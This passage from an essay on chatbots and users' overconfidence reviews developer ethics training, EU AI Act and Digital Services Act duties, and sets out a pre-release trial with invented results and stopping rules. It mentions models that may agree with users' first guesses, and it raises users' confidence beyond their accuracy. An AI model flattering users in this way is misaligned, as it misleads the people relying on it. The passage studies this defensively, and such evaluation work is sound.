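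If the benefit of a module fades between semesters, the benefit of a single course for new employees is unlikely to last for years. However, if the initial rise in students' self-rated ability was partly overconfidence, some of the fading may be better calibration rather than forgetting, and a survey of self-rated ability can't distinguish the two.

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* notes that most courses rely on such proxies, including students' satisfaction and their awareness of ethical dilemmas. None of the findings above comes from observing developers at work or concerns a course on how people form beliefs. The most similar training is calibration training, which has improved people's own calibration but carried over unevenly to other tasks. Those results don't show whether it would help anyone design a better chatbot.

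A large company could test whether training works without much difficulty by randomly assigning 60 product teams to one of three conditions: a short course on belief and confidence, a release form with a compulsory question about users' accuracy, or neither. Six months later, raters who did not know the teams' assignments could count how many trial plans measured whether users ended up right. Developers' knowledge would need a separate test, such as finding the flaw in an invented trial that counts only thumbs-up ratings. I expect the form would change more plans than the course, because teams would have to answer the question even if they had forgotten what the course taught. The course might still lead to better answers on the form.

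Until somebody runs such a study, companies should teach the people who write rewards and release tests the difference between approval and outcome feedback, but should not count this training as a safeguard. The training takes little effort, and confusing the two kinds of feedback can cause serious problems.

### What two European laws require

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act concerns training or something close to it. As adopted in 2024, it applies to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them in their work. Both must take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate or use AI systems for them. They must consider what these people already know, where they will use the systems, and whom the systems will affect. The duty took effect on 2 February 2025.

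The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can do. A company could meet its AI literacy duty under Article 4 whether or not its course covers how chatbots affect confidence, because the article sets no syllabus and does not require anyone to check how the product affects its users.

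In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this duty from companies. The Commission and the member states would instead encourage providers and deployers to take such measures. Negotiations continued into 2026 and could change the wording, so a company should check the current consolidated text before relying on either version. The two versions differ little in their effects on belief, since even the stronger one lets the company decide what the training covers.

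The Digital Services Act of 2022 addresses the effects more directly. Article 34 applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning that they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They must assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services at least once a year, and before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover how their recommender systems influence the risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which may include testing and adapting the recommender. The Commission's 2025 proposal on Article 4 would amend the AI Act but not these duties.

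The listed risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public health and mental well-being. Changed beliefs can contribute to several of these. If a platform's feed made parents wrongly certain that a vaccine was dangerous, the platform would have to treat that as a risk to public health. But the law does not list overconfidence as a risk. It also does not require platforms to survey what their users believe or how sure they are, so a platform that has not done such a survey could honestly report that it has no evidence of a problem.

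This scheme is hard to apply to chatbots. The duties depend on whether a service counts as an online platform or a search engine, and if a chatbot also searches the web, one part of it may count while another doesn't. Article 34 doesn't apply to smaller services, however they affect their users' beliefs.

Article 5 of the AI Act also prohibits some manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that leaves people 20 points too sure of their answers would often not meet those conditions. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, does mention beliefs when it describes harmful manipulation, a risk that developers of the most capable models should assess. But that description concerns strategic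 distortion, such as persuasion aimed at large populations, rather than more ordinary problems, such as a user who is overconfident in a wrong answer about her pension.

### A test before release

Suppose a company plans to replace the model behind its chatbot. In the usual trial, users give a thumbs-up to 71% of the new model's rated replies, compared with 64% for the current model, and they come back more often. A developer who had learned to separate approval from accuracy would notice that neither figure shows whether users ended up right. She might propose the following test:

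1. She draws 20 questions at random from those that users really ask about health, money and law, keeping only questions on which experts agree. Drawing them at random answers Gigerenzer's objection to quiz questions.
2. She recruits 1,500 people and randomly assigns 500 to work without AI, 500 to use the current model and 500 to use the new one. People without a chatbot would normally look things up, so the first group may use a search engine with its AI answers switched off.
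3. Everyone chooses one of four answers to each question and states how sure they are that it is right.
4. Nobody learns the correct answers until the whole study is over. She leaves out any question where a few weeks of believing the wrong answer could hurt someone.

Here are some invented results:

| | No AI | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 60% | 70% | 82% |
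| Accuracy | 55% | 59% | 58% |
| Confidence gap | 5 points | 11 points | 24 points |
| Brier score if everyone always stated their group's average confidence | 0.250 | 0.254 | 0.301 |

A company that measured only accuracy could truthfully report that people do better with the new model (58%) than without AI (55%). But their confidence has risen from 60% to 82%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 5 points to 24. Their Brier score is also worse, despite the higher accuracy.

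The harm depends on what people do with their confidence. Suppose they act on an answer without checking it whenever they feel at least 80% sure. Without AI, they feel that sure of 20 answers in 100, and 5 of those are wrong. With the new model, their overall accuracy is three points higher, but they feel that sure of 65 answers in 100. Only 62% of those are right, so they act on about 25 wrong answers, five times as many as without AI.

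The comparison includes a group with the current model because the company is deciding only whether to release the new one. The current model accounts for 6 points of the 19-point increase in the gap, and the release would add the other 13. If the developer had compared the new model only with no AI, she would have blamed it for the whole increase, and if she had compared it only with the current model, she would have missed that the current model also has a problem.

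She also needs to know how much chance could have affected these figures. If people's individual gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the 13-point difference is about 10.5 to 15.5 points. This calculation uses one gap per person rather than treating the 10,000 answers in each group as independent.

Next she would look for the cause. The new model may write longer explanations, which raised people's confidence when Steyvers and colleagues tested them, or it may agree with whatever people first suggest. She could give one new random group the same answers cut to a sentence each, and another a version of the model told to ignore the user's first guess. If confidence falls in either group but accuracy doesn't, the company has found something it can fix without giving up the new model.

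### Following people up and stopping a release

Two weeks later, everyone answers 20 new questions on the same topics, this time without AI. Suppose the group that never had a chatbot is still 60% sure and 55% right. People who used the current model are 64% sure and 56% right, and those who used the new one are 75% sure and 55% right. The new model's users have kept much of their confidence but are no more accurate than the group that never had a chatbot. Li and colleagues saw a smaller shift of this kind within a single session.

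If the new model's users had gone back to 60%, the overconfidence would be limited to answers they get from the chatbot, and clearer signs of doubt in those answers might be enough to correct it. The developer should also compare the first-day results of people who returned with those of people who did not, because even if 400 come back from each group, the new model may have put off a different kind of person from the current one.

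She has to write the rule for stopping the release before she sees any results, since afterwards almost any number can seem acceptable to a team that has spent a year on the model. An obvious rule would be to stop if the new model significantly increases the confidence gap. This rewards small tests, because a small test seldom finds anything significant. A better rule puts the burden the other way:

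- release only if the 95% interval rules out an increase of more than 5 points in the confidence gap, compared with the current model, both on the first day and at the follow-up;
- release only if the interval also rules out a fall of more than 3 points in accuracy.

With 500 people in each group, a model that leaves the gap unchanged would meet the 5-point limit on the first day about 98% of the time. With 50 in each group, it would do so only about a quarter of the time, so a company that wants to release its product has a reason to test larger groups. The invented model fails badly because its interval starts at 10.5 points, well above the limit.

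The limit on accuracy prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that answers every question with vague advice to consult a professional, which would lower people's confidence but be useless to them. A company could still meet both conditions by adding the same doubtful phrase to every answer, which lowers confidence equally in right and wrong answers. The developer should therefore also report how often people were surer of a right answer than of a wrong one, the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used.

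The choice of 5 points is a judgement about how much overconfidence is tolerable, and it can't be settled by statistics alone. A company might reasonably choose 2 points for a medical chatbot and 10 for one that suggests films. It should publish the number so that outsiders can challenge the choice.

Someone outside the product team should be able to stop the release, and anyone who overrules them should have to give written reasons. The team should also have a limited number of attempts. A model that really widens the gap by exactly 5 points has a 2.5% chance of passing the first-day test by luck, but if the team makes 20 trivial changes and tests each version on new people, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

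A rule like this will sometimes block a model that would have done more good than harm, and users as well as the company will lose out. The new model may write better code or explain algebra more clearly, and 20 questions about health, money and law would not measure either improvement. The company could release it for coding and algebra first, or change how it expresses doubt and test it again.

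The test cannot judge changes in political opinion, where no agreed answer exists, and it is far too small to reliably detect rare harms such as the delusional spirals in the chat logs. If a model seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a group of 500 would contain no case about 61% of the time. The company therefore has to keep looking for such harms after release, among people who are using the chatbot for their own reasons and may not know that anything is wrong.
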